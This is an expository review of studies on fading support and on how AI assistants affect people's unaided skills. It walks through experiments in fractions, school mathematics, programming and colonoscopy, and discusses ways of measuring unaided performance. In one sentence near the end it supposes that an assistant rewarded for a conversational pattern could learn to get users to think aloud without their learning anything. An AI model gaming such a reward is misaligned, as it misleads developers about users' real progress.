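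Two smaller analyses by overlapping teams had suggested differences that the larger collection of studies did not bear out. In *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2015), Belland, Walker and colleagues found better results when support did not fade than when it faded on a fixed timetable. They attributed 30% of the variability in outcomes to differences in fading, and advised designers against fixed fading. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics*, which covered 35 studies and 97 outcomes, found that support adapted to learners' performance did significantly better than support that faded on a fixed timetable.

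Belland and colleagues also compared the rules by which support changed and found no significant difference among them. This does not fit well with the explanation that adaptive fading helps but fading on a fixed timetable does harm, so that averaging the two makes faded support look no better than constant support.

A more plausible explanation is lack of data. Even a large meta-analysis can contain few studies of a particular kind of fading, and many studies in this one contributed several of its 333 outcomes, so the outcomes are not all independent. With few cases in a category, a moderate advantage could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the finding does not show that fading makes no difference.

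The comparison is also between studies that faded support and studies that didn't. Researchers randomly assigned learners to scaffolding or no scaffolding within a study, but each study's designers chose whether to fade it. They may be more inclined to fade help in long courses or with difficult material, and those conditions could reduce the measured benefit regardless of fading.

Whether help needs to fade also depends on how much of the task it does. In an open-ended task, such as deciding where to build a power plant, a program might prompt students to list the advantages and drawbacks of each site. Students still have to work these out themselves, so they lose little practice if the prompt stays until the end of the course. A student who is given a finished SQL query, however, gets almost no practice at writing one. The pooled result is good evidence that prompts and similar supports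 need not always fade, but weak evidence about help that does the whole task.

Research on problem-based learning, in which students learn a subject by working on realistic problems, has the same gap. A research summary by the Australian Catholic University (ACU) rates both fading scaffolding and adding more of it as beneficial. But these ratings come from comparisons with students who had no scaffolding, so they don't show that changing the amount is better than keeping it constant.

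### Feedback and physical help in motor learning

Researchers who study movement ask a similar question about feedback. A coach who comments on every throw tells the learner what to correct, but the learner may come to rely on those comments instead of noticing her own errors. Giving feedback less often is meant to prevent this. Experimenters have to test learners later, without feedback, to find out whether it works.

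*Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* (2022) describes an experiment in which some learners could ask for feedback on their throws whenever they liked. When they asked, the experimenter showed them a video of their throw, pointed out the most important fault and told them how to fix it. Each learner in a "yoked" group got feedback on the same schedule as a partner in the first group, but had no say in it. On a delayed test, the learners who had chosen when to get feedback threw more accurately and with better form than every other group, but not faster than the yoked group.

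Yoking, which the circuits trial lacked, keeps the amount and timing of help equal, so a difference between the groups must come from the choice itself. For the same reason, the throwing experiment cannot show whether less feedback is better than more. The review's subtitle calls the wider research on self-chosen feedback "underpowered, biased, and lacking evidential value", so the throwing result is a weak basis for letting users decide when help should fade.

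In stroke rehabilitation, a robot can guide a patient's arm along a path that the patient cannot yet follow alone. But if the robot corrects every deviation, the patient can relax and the arm will still follow the path. Engineers therefore designed "assist-as-needed" controllers, which are programs that try to supply only the force the patient lacks.

The following rule, with invented numbers, illustrates how such a controller can work. After each movement, it sets the force for the next one:

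Next force = 0.9 × current force + 0.5 × error

Force is in newtons, and the error is the arm's distance from the path in millimetres. Suppose the robot starts with 10 newtons and the arm stays on the path. The force falls to 9 newtons, then 8.1, and is about 3.5 after ten movements. If the arm then strays by 4 millimetres, the next force is 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 4, or about 5.1 newtons. The robot helps more when the patient strays and otherwise gradually reduces its help.

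The factor of 0.9 is essential because it reduces the force even when the arm stays on the path, so the patient has to contribute more to keep it there. With a factor of 1, the force would stay at 10 newtons even if the robot was keeping the arm on the path with no effort from the patient.

Testing the patient in this way leaves a small, permanent error. For someone who will always need 5 newtons of help, the error settles at about 1 millimetre, where the force added for the error exactly replaces the force removed. A designer can reduce the error by making the help decline more slowly, but a patient who is capable of more will then keep getting unnecessary help for longer. A machine can use this rule to avoid encouraging passivity, but only trials with patients can show whether they recover better as a result.

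### What carries over to general-purpose assistants

An AI assistant that writes complete queries is in the same position as the robot with a factor of 1. Every list is correct, so it gets no signal to help less. The contingent rule alone cannot fix this, because the assistant's success is not evidence of the analyst's skill. The assistant would have to occasionally leave out a small part of the query and see whether she could supply it.

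The Monday query is a good candidate for this. Like the circuit problems, it has the same steps each time, and running it gives the analyst some immediate evidence of whether her attempt worked. The circuits trial suggests that the assistant should adjust its help based on her attempts, not on how many weeks have passed. If she gets the date condition wrong, it should show her that part again before asking her to do more.

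Much of the analyst's other work is less suited to fading. The pupils in these trials followed a curriculum whose designers had chosen the problems, broken them into steps and made sure each skill came up again. A general-purpose assistant does not choose its user's next task. The analyst might ask for a query on Monday, a letter to a supplier on Tuesday and a chart on Thursday, then not need another chart until spring. The assistant could hardly fade its help with charts when she asks for them so rarely, and by spring she might have forgotten what she had learned.

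The evidence also covers few kinds of task. Sharmin and colleagues point out that research on worked examples and fading is about solving problems, so it does not predict which kind of help would best teach people to write their own mathematics problems. The same caution applies to drafting a letter or planning a project. Trials of newer technology do not necessarily fill this gap. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing*, a nine-week study of people writing in a second language, compared personalised coaching from generative AI with ready-made prompts, but did not vary how quickly support faded.

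The pupils' purpose and situation were also different. They were in a lesson or study session to learn. A blank step took them a few minutes, and a wrong answer had no consequences outside the exercise. When the analyst leaves a condition out of a query, a manager may be waiting for the list. She can also get the complete query from another assistant, which would end the fading and leave the first assistant with no record of the switch. None of these trials measured how many people would keep using a tutor that gave them less help each week when they could get full help elsewhere.

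## What happens when AI help is taken away?

In experiments with AI assistants, people usually work on a task with an assistant, then lose it all at once and do similar tasks alone. A drop in their results is weak evidence that the assistant harmed their skills, since almost anyone does worse after losing a useful tool. If the analyst gets ten queries out of ten right with her assistant and three without it, she may have been able to write only those three before she ever used it. The experiments therefore need a control group that never had the assistant, and should compare the two groups when both work alone.

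### Fractions and reading comprehension

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which began with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and became harder. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems but not for the last three. The control group did all 15 alone. Participants knew the assistant would be missing for some problems, but not which ones. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer.

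Participants could also skip a problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the results, so skipping only saved them effort. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the share of skipped problems as a measure of persistence.

In all three experiments, people with the assistant solved more problems than the control group and skipped fewer. On the final three problems, which both groups did alone, the people who had used the assistant solved fewer and skipped more.

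| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. Before comparing the groups, the researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. A participant with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. These rules removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but 6 of the 191 with AI, so more of the weakest solvers stayed in the AI group.

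Liu and colleagues ran the second experiment, with 667 people, to correct this. They screened participants with three easy problems before anyone saw the assistant, and this time lost about 12% of each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar showing solutions the participants had already seen, so that both groups lost something from their screens before the test. The gap in solved problems shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, or about 0.19 standard deviations. The gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

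The third experiment used reading questions like those in American college entrance tests. Its 201 participants answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three alone. The gap was 13 points, and the difference in skipping was significant, although the researchers also counted any answer in under five seconds as a skip. The three experiments are good evidence that people solve fewer problems after this kind of help. The evidence that they give up more easily is weaker, because the largest and most careful of the fraction experiments did not clearly show it.

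Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why persistence might fall. People who have watched a machine finish tasks in seconds may come to find ordinary effort excessive, and people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they are capable of. The lower scores may also simply reflect less practice. By the time of the test, the control group had practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, while someone who had copied every answer had practised on none. The experiments do not separate these explanations. They also do not show how long the effect lasts, because the test began as soon as the assistant was removed.

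### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second fraction experiment, participants who had the assistant reported how they had mainly used it. Most (61%) had asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% had not used it. On the final problems, those who had asked for answers solved 65% and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, which was close to the control group's 77% and 7%.

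These results don't show that asking for hints protected people, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for hints may already have been more capable or more interested in fractions. The people who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group, although both groups had worked without AI. An unused sidebar can hardly have taught them anything, so they were probably better at fractions, or keener, to begin with. The pretest did not detect a significant difference between the groups, but it had only three problems, and they were easy. Liu and colleagues caution that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

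An experimenter can get around this by deciding who receives answers and who receives hints.

### The school trial

Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions over one term. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised and took an exam with their books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

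The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. The control classes had their textbook and notes. The second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which looked the same and used the same model but had instructions to give hints and withhold the solution.

The table gives the control group's average and, for the other two groups, that average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot. All scores are out of 100.

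| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice and about the same in the exam. A standard calculation puts the true effect of GPT Tutor on the exam between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 2, so the trial is unlikely to have missed a large benefit. GPT Tutor's hints prevented the harm seen with GPT Base, but the higher practice scores did not lead to better exam results than practising with a textbook.

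The two chatbots differed in more than their use of hints. GPT Tutor's instructions, which appear in an early version of the paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, also included correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Base had neither, and when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Perhaps the students who used it did badly in the exam because they had learned wrong methods from it.

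Bastani and colleagues tested this possibility. If wrong methods were to blame, students should have done worst on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning, but the researchers found no such pattern. GPT Base's arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students at this level should catch an arithmetic error if they read the solution. The most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer. These findings suggest that students were copying answers. A fourth group, with a chatbot that had the correct solutions and was free to reveal them, would have been a more direct test.

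Students misjudged how the chatbots had affected them. Those with GPT Base did not believe they had learned less than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done better in the exam. A developer relying on users' own ratings would have been misled about both chatbots.

GPT Tutor follows part of the contingent rule by starting with as little information as possible and adding more if the student still struggles. But its instructions contain nothing about reducing help from problem to problem or over the months. The trial compared two kinds of help and removed both abruptly before the exam.

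### Writing and repairing code

The analyst is more like a programmer who has to learn an unfamiliar tool while getting work done. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied developers who were learning a new programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Developers who used AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it, according to the summary in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Liu and colleagues list Shen and Tamkin's study among those with small samples.

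In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tried to preserve the speed of AI assistance while making novices understand the code. The participants were 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses who knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a framework for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build a course-scheduling application. One group of 26 worked without AI. A second could insert code from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one click. A third used the same model but had to explain how the code worked before each insertion. A second language model graded the explanation from 1 to 5, and the insert button stayed locked until the participant scored at least 3. Participants needed an average of 2.4 attempts to unlock it.

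Both AI groups finished the application. The group with unrestricted AI took an average of 48 minutes, and the group that explained its code took 65. The group without AI used nearly all of its time and met 42% of the requirements. The experimenter then removed the AI and put a bug in each participant's program that made newly added courses disappear when the page reloaded. Within half an hour, 18 of the 26 people who had worked without AI fixed the bug, compared with 16 of those who had explained their code and 6 of the 26 who had used unrestricted AI.

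The difference between 6 and 16 is large for groups of this size, but the test favoured the second AI group. Each time the program blocked an insertion, it prompted participants to explain how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the information the application keeps. The fault was in a state update, so participants had already practised explaining the part that later broke. Some said this was how they knew where to look. A fault elsewhere in the code would have been a fairer test of general understanding.

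The six successful people with unrestricted AI asked it for explanations about four times each, while the others hardly asked at all. As with the fractions, this may reflect differences between the people themselves. The required explanations are stronger evidence because participants did not choose them. Sankaranarayanan kept the required score at 3 throughout and left fading for future work, so this study also tested a constant form of help.

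LeetCoach is a programming assistant that never gives complete solutions. It asks users to think about the next step and discusses mistakes in general terms. Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues tested it with 19 students in *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, classing nine of them as novices after a short quiz. Students had about ten minutes for each of three problems on the same topic. They worked on the first without help, a slightly harder one with LeetCoach, and the third without help.

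The novices hardly improved while they had LeetCoach, but on the third problem, without it, they passed more of the automatic checks than on the first and nearly caught up with the advanced students. One would hope to see this pattern from help that slows people down and teaches them something. However, the gains were not statistically significant, and the study had no control group, so the novices might have improved just as much from practice if they had solved the second problem alone. No experts checked whether the first and third problems were equally hard.

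### An experiment in which AI access helped

Unrestricted access to AI does not always leave people worse off. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. All could read an introductory text and search the web. Students in half the classrooms, chosen at random, could also use AI and had ChatGPT open on the screen. About 70% of them used it.

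Students who had access to AI averaged 7.2 percentage points more than the control group on a test taken immediately afterwards without AI. The control group scored 56.3%. A week later, the students who had used AI were still 3.9 points ahead (about 0.21 standard deviations), with the control group scoring 50.0%. They also wrote better essays in that second session, when nobody had any help.

These students gained from AI while the participants in the fraction experiments lost, perhaps partly because they had to learn different kinds of things. A student who asks ChatGPT how gene editing works gets an explanation of what the later test covers. People learn to add fractions largely by doing it, so they miss a chance to practise each time they copy an answer. In Contractor and Reyes's logs, 56% of the students with access asked for explanations of concepts, and students with access spent a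 little less of their time writing and a little more reading and searching.

The participants' motives also differed. The undergraduates knew from the start that they were supposed to learn the topic and would be tested on it, and their pay depended on how well they did. The people working on fractions earned the same whether they learned or not, and could get each answer by typing one word. The analyst is in some ways more like the second group, because her manager is waiting for her list.

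The benefit also seems to depend on what students delegate. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users as working with it and 9% as having it do the work for them, with most of the rest doing both. The students who had it write for them handed in higher-rated essays at first, but a week later the advantage was gone. That 9% is probably fewer than ten people, and they chose to use AI this way, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it resembles the difference between answer-seekers and hint-seekers in the fraction experiment, and it appeared over a longer period.

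### People who already have the skill

All these experiments involve people who are learning or using fairly elementary skills. To find out whether the analyst's experienced colleague would lose his SQL skills, a researcher would have to study experts over months of ordinary work, but few employers would let them decide at random who gets AI.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is an observational study of experts. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. The study compares doctors' work before and after exposure to such software and raises the possibility that their own skill declined. Its advantage is that it involves real patients and a skill that doctors need if the software fails.

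A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. Suppose a hospital's doctors used the new software mainly for patients likely to have growths. The patients examined without AI would then be healthier than before, and doctors would find fewer growths in them even if their skill were unchanged. A heavier workload or a change of staff could have a similar effect. Similar hospitals that had not yet introduced the software would make a useful comparison, since a general change in patients or workload should affect them as well. Liu and colleagues reasonably class the colonoscopy study as correlational evidence.

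Other studies of professionals have found gains. Contractor and Reyes report that in a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues, using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. They also cite evidence consistent with learning among customer-support staff. Experienced professionals therefore do not always lose skill when they use AI. Senior lawyers may be better able to see why a suggested draft works, but the result alone does not establish why they improved.

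People can also find it hard to work without AI for reasons other than a loss of skill. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, some employed and some students, to go without language models for four working days. They wrote about their experience each time they felt the urge to use one. They misjudged how long tasks would take and accepted lower standards in their writing. One described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Participants also put off some jobs until the study was over.

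All ten believed that language models had impeded their development of skills. These are self-reports from people the researchers had recruited because they were heavy users, and nobody measured how well they worked. Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as signs that working habits had adapted to the technology, and caution against treating them as evidence of lost skill. Someone who postpones a task because help will return on Friday may still be able to do it without help. Some people who skipped problems in the experiments on persistence could also have been able to solve them.

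The four days also had some benefits. Participants reported understanding their work more clearly and feeling that it was their own. One graduate student concluded that she did not need to be able to write code without a language model, because she was a researcher and not a developer. She saw relying on one as a choice about where to spend her effort.

### Sudden removal and gradual withdrawal

The experiments above show that some kinds of AI help can leave people worse at a task than if they had done it alone. This is a reason to change the help, but fading is only one way to do so. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school and the required explanations in the programming study both avoided most of the harm without fading. Perhaps complete answers cause the harm and constant hints are harmless.

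A small change to the fraction experiments would help settle this. One group could have full answers available for all 11 practice problems, as before. A second could have full answers for the first four, hints for the next four, and only a check on the result for the last three. A third could have hints throughout. If the second group did better than the first but no better than the third, having fewer full answers would be enough to explain the benefit. The experimenter should also test everyone again after a week, because fading might only reduce the initial disruption of losing the assistant, in which case its advantage would disappear after the first few minutes.

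A longer trial would be better still. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which reports a trial in UK classrooms, recommends giving each student the same type of support throughout a study and following students for several months with outside tests. The UK trial's design could not show whether the immediate gains would last.

Researchers also know little about how today's tutors adjust help from moment to moment. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reviews work on language-model tutors instructed not to give answers away. It identifies no earlier study of whether such a tutor changes its help as a student remains stuck. A tutor that cannot reliably adjust its help within one problem is unlikely to judge well when to withdraw it over a term.

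Students can also turn to an ordinary chatbot, so it matters whether a tutor changes how they use one. In a graduate robotics course, 66 students spent six weeks with either a tutor that asked Socratic questions or one that helped them write better prompts. Fifty-two students then used an unrestricted language model for a three-week project. Students had considered the Socratic tutor less efficient, but those who had used it were more likely to use the unrestricted model to understand the material. They had also learned more in the later sessions with the tutor. If habits like these last, a tutor could reduce dependence without controlling what its students use afterwards. But both groups started with a guided tutor, so the study does not show how either would have fared with an unrestricted model from the start.

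*Fading the Digital Scaffold* (2026) explicitly studies the fading of AI help. Trainee teachers at the University of Cyprus worked for 12 weeks with two specialised chatbots in turn. The first was meant to train them to check evidence and look for bias, and the second to build arguments. The trainees' scores on a standard multiple-choice test of critical thinking did not improve significantly, which the study attributes to their high starting scores. Their writing without AI improved significantly in both scepticism towards evidence and logic.

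The writing samples are a relevant measure because the trainees wrote them without the chatbots. But the published abstract mentions no comparison group, and 12 weeks of a teaching course could improve trainees' arguments without any AI. The abstract also says the trainees moved from one chatbot to another, but it describes no stage at which either chatbot gradually reduced its help. The improvement could have come from fading, but it could also have come from constant coaching or the rest of the course.

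## How can a user's unaided performance be measured?

A developer who wants an assistant to leave its users more capable needs to know what they can do without it. The developer's existing records mostly cover assisted work. For the analyst, these are fifty requests and fifty queries. They show what she and the assistant achieved together, but people differ in how much of the joint work they do themselves.

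### Why assisted work is a poor guide

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested how well assisted work predicts unaided work. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles in which five clues fix the order of six objects, earning one point per solved puzzle. Everyone worked alone in a short first phase and again in the last phase. For the 20 minutes in between, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group had no AI, and the other two could use a simulated AI that never made mistakes. Each request revealed the position of one object and deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

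In the last phase, people who had asked the AI for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. Wu and colleagues then fitted one line to everyone's results to predict final scores from middle-phase scores. The predictions were 0.22 objects per minute too high for people who had used the AI and 0.15 too low for the rest. Among people with the same middle-phase score, those who had used the AI could therefore be expected to score about 0.37 lower in the last phase, roughly a tenth of the average.

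This does not show that asking for help made people worse, because participants chose whether to ask. Of the 82 who had access, 33 never did, and those who asked may have been learning more slowly anyway. The price of help was set at random, so comparing groups by price is a fairer test, but the result was weak. From the first phase to the last, scores rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive AI and 1.32 with cheap AI. The difference between no AI and cheap AI was significant only by a lenient standard, a one-sided test at the 10% level. Whatever the cause, the assisted scores overstated what people who had used help could do alone.

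Assisted scores can even rank people in the wrong order of unaided ability. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), people finished a game of Othello with a coach that ran on GPT-5.5, then finished two similar games alone. Among the 97 who completed every game, the correlation between assisted and unaided scores was −0.31, so those who did better with the coach tended to do worse without it. One participant typed "where?!" and then "now?" four times, and won the assisted game with 33 of the 64 discs, but averaged 24 alone. Another asked about general principles and lost the assisted game with 19 discs, then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study.

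### When a correct answer carries no information

Knowledge tracing allows for lucky guesses, but it can't tell who has a skill if help makes people who lack it as accurate as people who have it. Suppose that people who lack the skill answer correctly 90% of the time with help, and that people who have it slip 10% of the time. Both groups then answer correctly 90% of the time, so an estimated probability of 0.30 that a user has the skill stays at 0.30 whether the user's answer is right or wrong.

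The method then adds its allowance for learning, which at the rate of 0.10 used earlier raises the estimate to 0.37 after one assisted answer. The estimate keeps rising with each further assisted answer, right or wrong, and passes the mastery threshold of 0.95 on the 26th. The analyst would therefore count as having mastered her query after six months of pasting it in, only because the model assumes that every opportunity teaches something.

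The standard model also uses the same slip and guess probabilities for every respondent, as *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) explains. With a chatbot, the chance of success without the skill depends on the chatbot's reply. This chance is low if the assistant only confirms that the analyst has chosen the right tables, and close to 1 if the assistant writes the query.

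Designers of tutoring systems can give students less credit for steps completed with help. *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (2022) cites work by Beck and colleagues in which the estimated probability that a student already knew a concept fell to about half when she had help. The designers of the system described in the paper therefore gave less credit for a good step that followed a hint, and they could base the reduction on how much of the step the hint contained. Replies in free conversation don't contain a fixed portion of a task, so a developer needs to see at least some work that the user does alone.

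### Tests before and after

The simplest method is to test users without help, let them use the assistant for several weeks, and then test them again without help. This shows how much each person's unaided performance changed, but not why. If the analyst writes two queries out of ten correctly in January and five in April, she may have learned from the assistant, from a colleague or from the January test.

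This problem is central to *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026), which uses the term "residual human state" for what a person carries forward from using AI, such as skills, habits of reliance and biases. The paper defines the effect of one history of use as the difference between the state it leaves and the state another history would have left in the same person at the same time. If the analyst reached five correct queries by April but would have reached six with a different assistant, her assistant's effect was minus one, even though she improved by three.

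Growth can also come out negative for reasons unrelated to harm. Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), in *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning*, tested 95 German pupils aged 14 and 15 before and after about half an hour with a language model. The average score fell from 68% to 53%. Half an hour with the model is unlikely to have made the pupils that much worse at mathematics. They may have been tired, or the second test may have been harder for them, since it used different questions, although the researchers had matched the two sets by official difficulty ratings. A comparison group that took both tests without the AI would have helped show how much of the fall came from the change of questions. The researchers sensibly used the first test to adjust for what pupils already knew, and did not attribute the fall to the AI.

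Users must spend time on two tests that don't help them finish any task of their own, which is easier to ask of a pupil than of an analyst at work. The privacy demands are moderate, because someone must link the two scores to the same person but nobody has to read that person's conversations.

### Probes during ordinary use

A probe is a task given without help to measure unaided performance. A developer can spread probes through ordinary use instead of setting an exam. For example, the assistant could ask the analyst once a month to write the date condition before it offers any help. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes regular "AI-off" windows for this purpose. The rate of drift is the change in average unaided performance from one window to the next, divided by the time between them. If a user's success rate is 70% in March and 61% in June,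 the drift is minus 3 percentage points a month, even if the assisted work looks good. Further probes make familiar tasks harder or use a different mix of tasks.

This proposal has been tried only in simulation, where the program can read the simulated person's skill directly. A real person can be tired, guess, ask another chatbot or skip the question. Each probe also gives the person some practice, so frequent probes change the skill they measure.

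An undergraduate statistics course in Tehran used something close to this design. Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Access*, compared students who practised with no language model, with unrestricted use of one, or with the same model and rules for asking it for reasoning and stepwise hints. All took a quiz without help each week and a final exam without help two weeks after the last quiz. In the fourth week, the assisted practice scores and the unaided quiz scores ranked the groups differently:

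| Help during practice | Practice score | Quiz score without help |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 52 | 50 |
| Unrestricted use | 66 | 57 |
| Guided use | 52 | 73 |

These figures cover only 37 students. Students were not randomly assigned to groups, and the researchers moved four of them between groups based on how they had actually used the model. The table is therefore weak evidence for guided use, but it shows how practice scores can fail to reflect a difference in unaided scores.

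Probes show when a person's skill is rising or falling, but not whether the assistant caused the change. They are particularly useful for the analyst's experienced colleague, whose decline could otherwise go unnoticed until the assistant was unavailable. Probes also take time. The Tehran quizzes took nearly an hour and a half each. A single date condition might take the analyst only a minute or two, but she may have to do it on a morning when her manager is waiting.

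Repeated probes also create a dated record of the tasks a person failed, which an employer might want to see. Students in Tehran gave written consent for researchers to use their chats, scores, timestamps and activity records, and taking part did not affect their official grades. Some users will refuse probes, and if the least confident refuse most often, the average score will overstate users' unaided performance.

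### Inference from conversation logs

Estimating skill from conversations takes none of the user's time. Li and colleagues had language models label every message that their Othello players sent to the coach. Players who explained their own thinking more often later did better alone (a correlation of 0.36). Those who asked outright for a move more often did worse alone (−0.22), although they scored higher while they had the coach's help.

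A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in players' ranks, which is too little to judge any one player reliably. The labels also vary in reliability. When a human coder checked a sample without seeing the models' answers, agreement was almost perfect on requests for solutions (a kappa of 0.94) but only 0.62 on thinking aloud. Players also chose how they talked to the coach, so those who explained their moves may have been paying closer attention to the board. The researchers still found the association after adjusting for players' skill before they used the coach, but they concede that their measures of skill barely predicted unaided results, even among players who had no AI.

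Simple counts from a log may miss what predicts later performance. Abdelghani and colleagues found that summaries of a whole session did not improve on predictions from the first test, but the direction of change within the session did. Pupils whose requests moved towards explanations and methods, and away from answers and checks, did better afterwards than pupils who moved the other way. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the number of requests for help did not predict gains in skill once they allowed for starting ability. The share of time people spent on a puzzle before asking did predict gains, though only modestly and with wide uncertainty.

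That measure is hard to get from an ordinary chat log. If ten minutes pass before the analyst asks for a query, she may have spent them trying to write it herself or making coffee, and the software would have to monitor her screen to distinguish the two. Even without screen monitoring, inferring skill from logs intrudes heavily on privacy, because a person or program has to process everything the user writes. The inference identifies a pattern that tends to accompany unaided skill, and a developer would have to check that pattern against real unaided tests. If the pattern were also used as a reward, an assistant could learn to get users to think aloud whether or not they learned anything.

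### Random assignment of helping policies

To separate the assistant's effect from other influences, a developer can randomly assign users to different helping policies, or rules for how much help to give and when. For example, half the analysts in a large firm could get complete queries and half could get help that fades. Both groups would attend the same training days, have the same helpful colleagues and take the same tests. If their average unaided results differed by more than chance would produce, the difference would be due to the policy.

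Random assignment still requires tests or probes to measure performance, but it makes their results much easier to interpret. It also reduces the need to read conversations, since the comparison requires only each user's group and scores. However, some users get worse help during the experiment, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The experiment estimates the policy's average effect, not its effect on any one analyst, and that average includes users who got annoyed and switched to another chatbot.

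An experiment that assigns whole groups to conditions can also be less informative than its number of participants suggests. The Turkish school trial assigned chatbots by class, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed it with methods suited to 44 classes distributed unequally across the conditions. They still estimated that unrestricted GPT-4 lowered exam scores by 5.4 points out of 100, but the plausible range was from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 1.5. The reanalysis still found gains during practice, but the harm is less certain than the original analysis suggested.

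### Delayed tests on new problems

The exam in Turkey came minutes after practice on very similar problems, so a student could do well on it by briefly remembering a method. If the analyst took a similar test, she might reproduce the Monday query from memory but be unable to write one about suppliers and invoices. A test a month later with unfamiliar tables would show whether she had retained the skill and could apply it to new data.

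One delayed test is better than none, but several give a clearer picture. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen, in which 375 people who held a strong misconception about psychology had a conversation with an AI or read a text. Immediately afterwards, belief in the misconception was 37 points lower on a 100-point scale among people whose AI had challenged it than among people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. Two months later the gap was 21 points. This narrowing overstates how much of the benefit wore off, because belief had risen by only 6 points among the people whose AI had challenged them and had fallen by about 10 points among the others. The exact split depends on assumptions about people who dropped out, but belief clearly fell in the comparison group.

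The result of a test can depend on which problems it includes. In another experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss, medical students practised diagnosis with an AI that was right about most cases but consistently wrong about one type. When they later worked alone, they got 26% of that type wrong, compared with 1% for students who had never used the AI. On other cases they made slightly fewer errors than the comparison group. A test that left out the type the AI got wrong would have made practising with it look harmless.

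### How many users a comparison needs

Even a well-designed comparison needs many people, because one probe says so little about each of them. Suppose that 50% of users pass a probe after months with an ordinary assistant and 55% pass after months with one that fades its help. Each user takes one probe. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The approximate number needed in each group is:

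n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The 0.25 is the variance of a pass-or-fail result when the chance of passing is about half, and the 0.05 is the difference to detect. The two groups together need about 3,140 users. Detecting a rise of one percentage point instead of five would require 25 times as many, because the difference is squared.

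Giving each user more probes reduces the number of users needed, but only to a limit. If users' own chances of passing vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 380 users per group would be enough with ten probes each. Adding more probes could not bring that number below about 250, because the groups would still differ by chance in their members' ability. A test before the experiment would reduce this problem by letting the developer compare users who started at a similar level.

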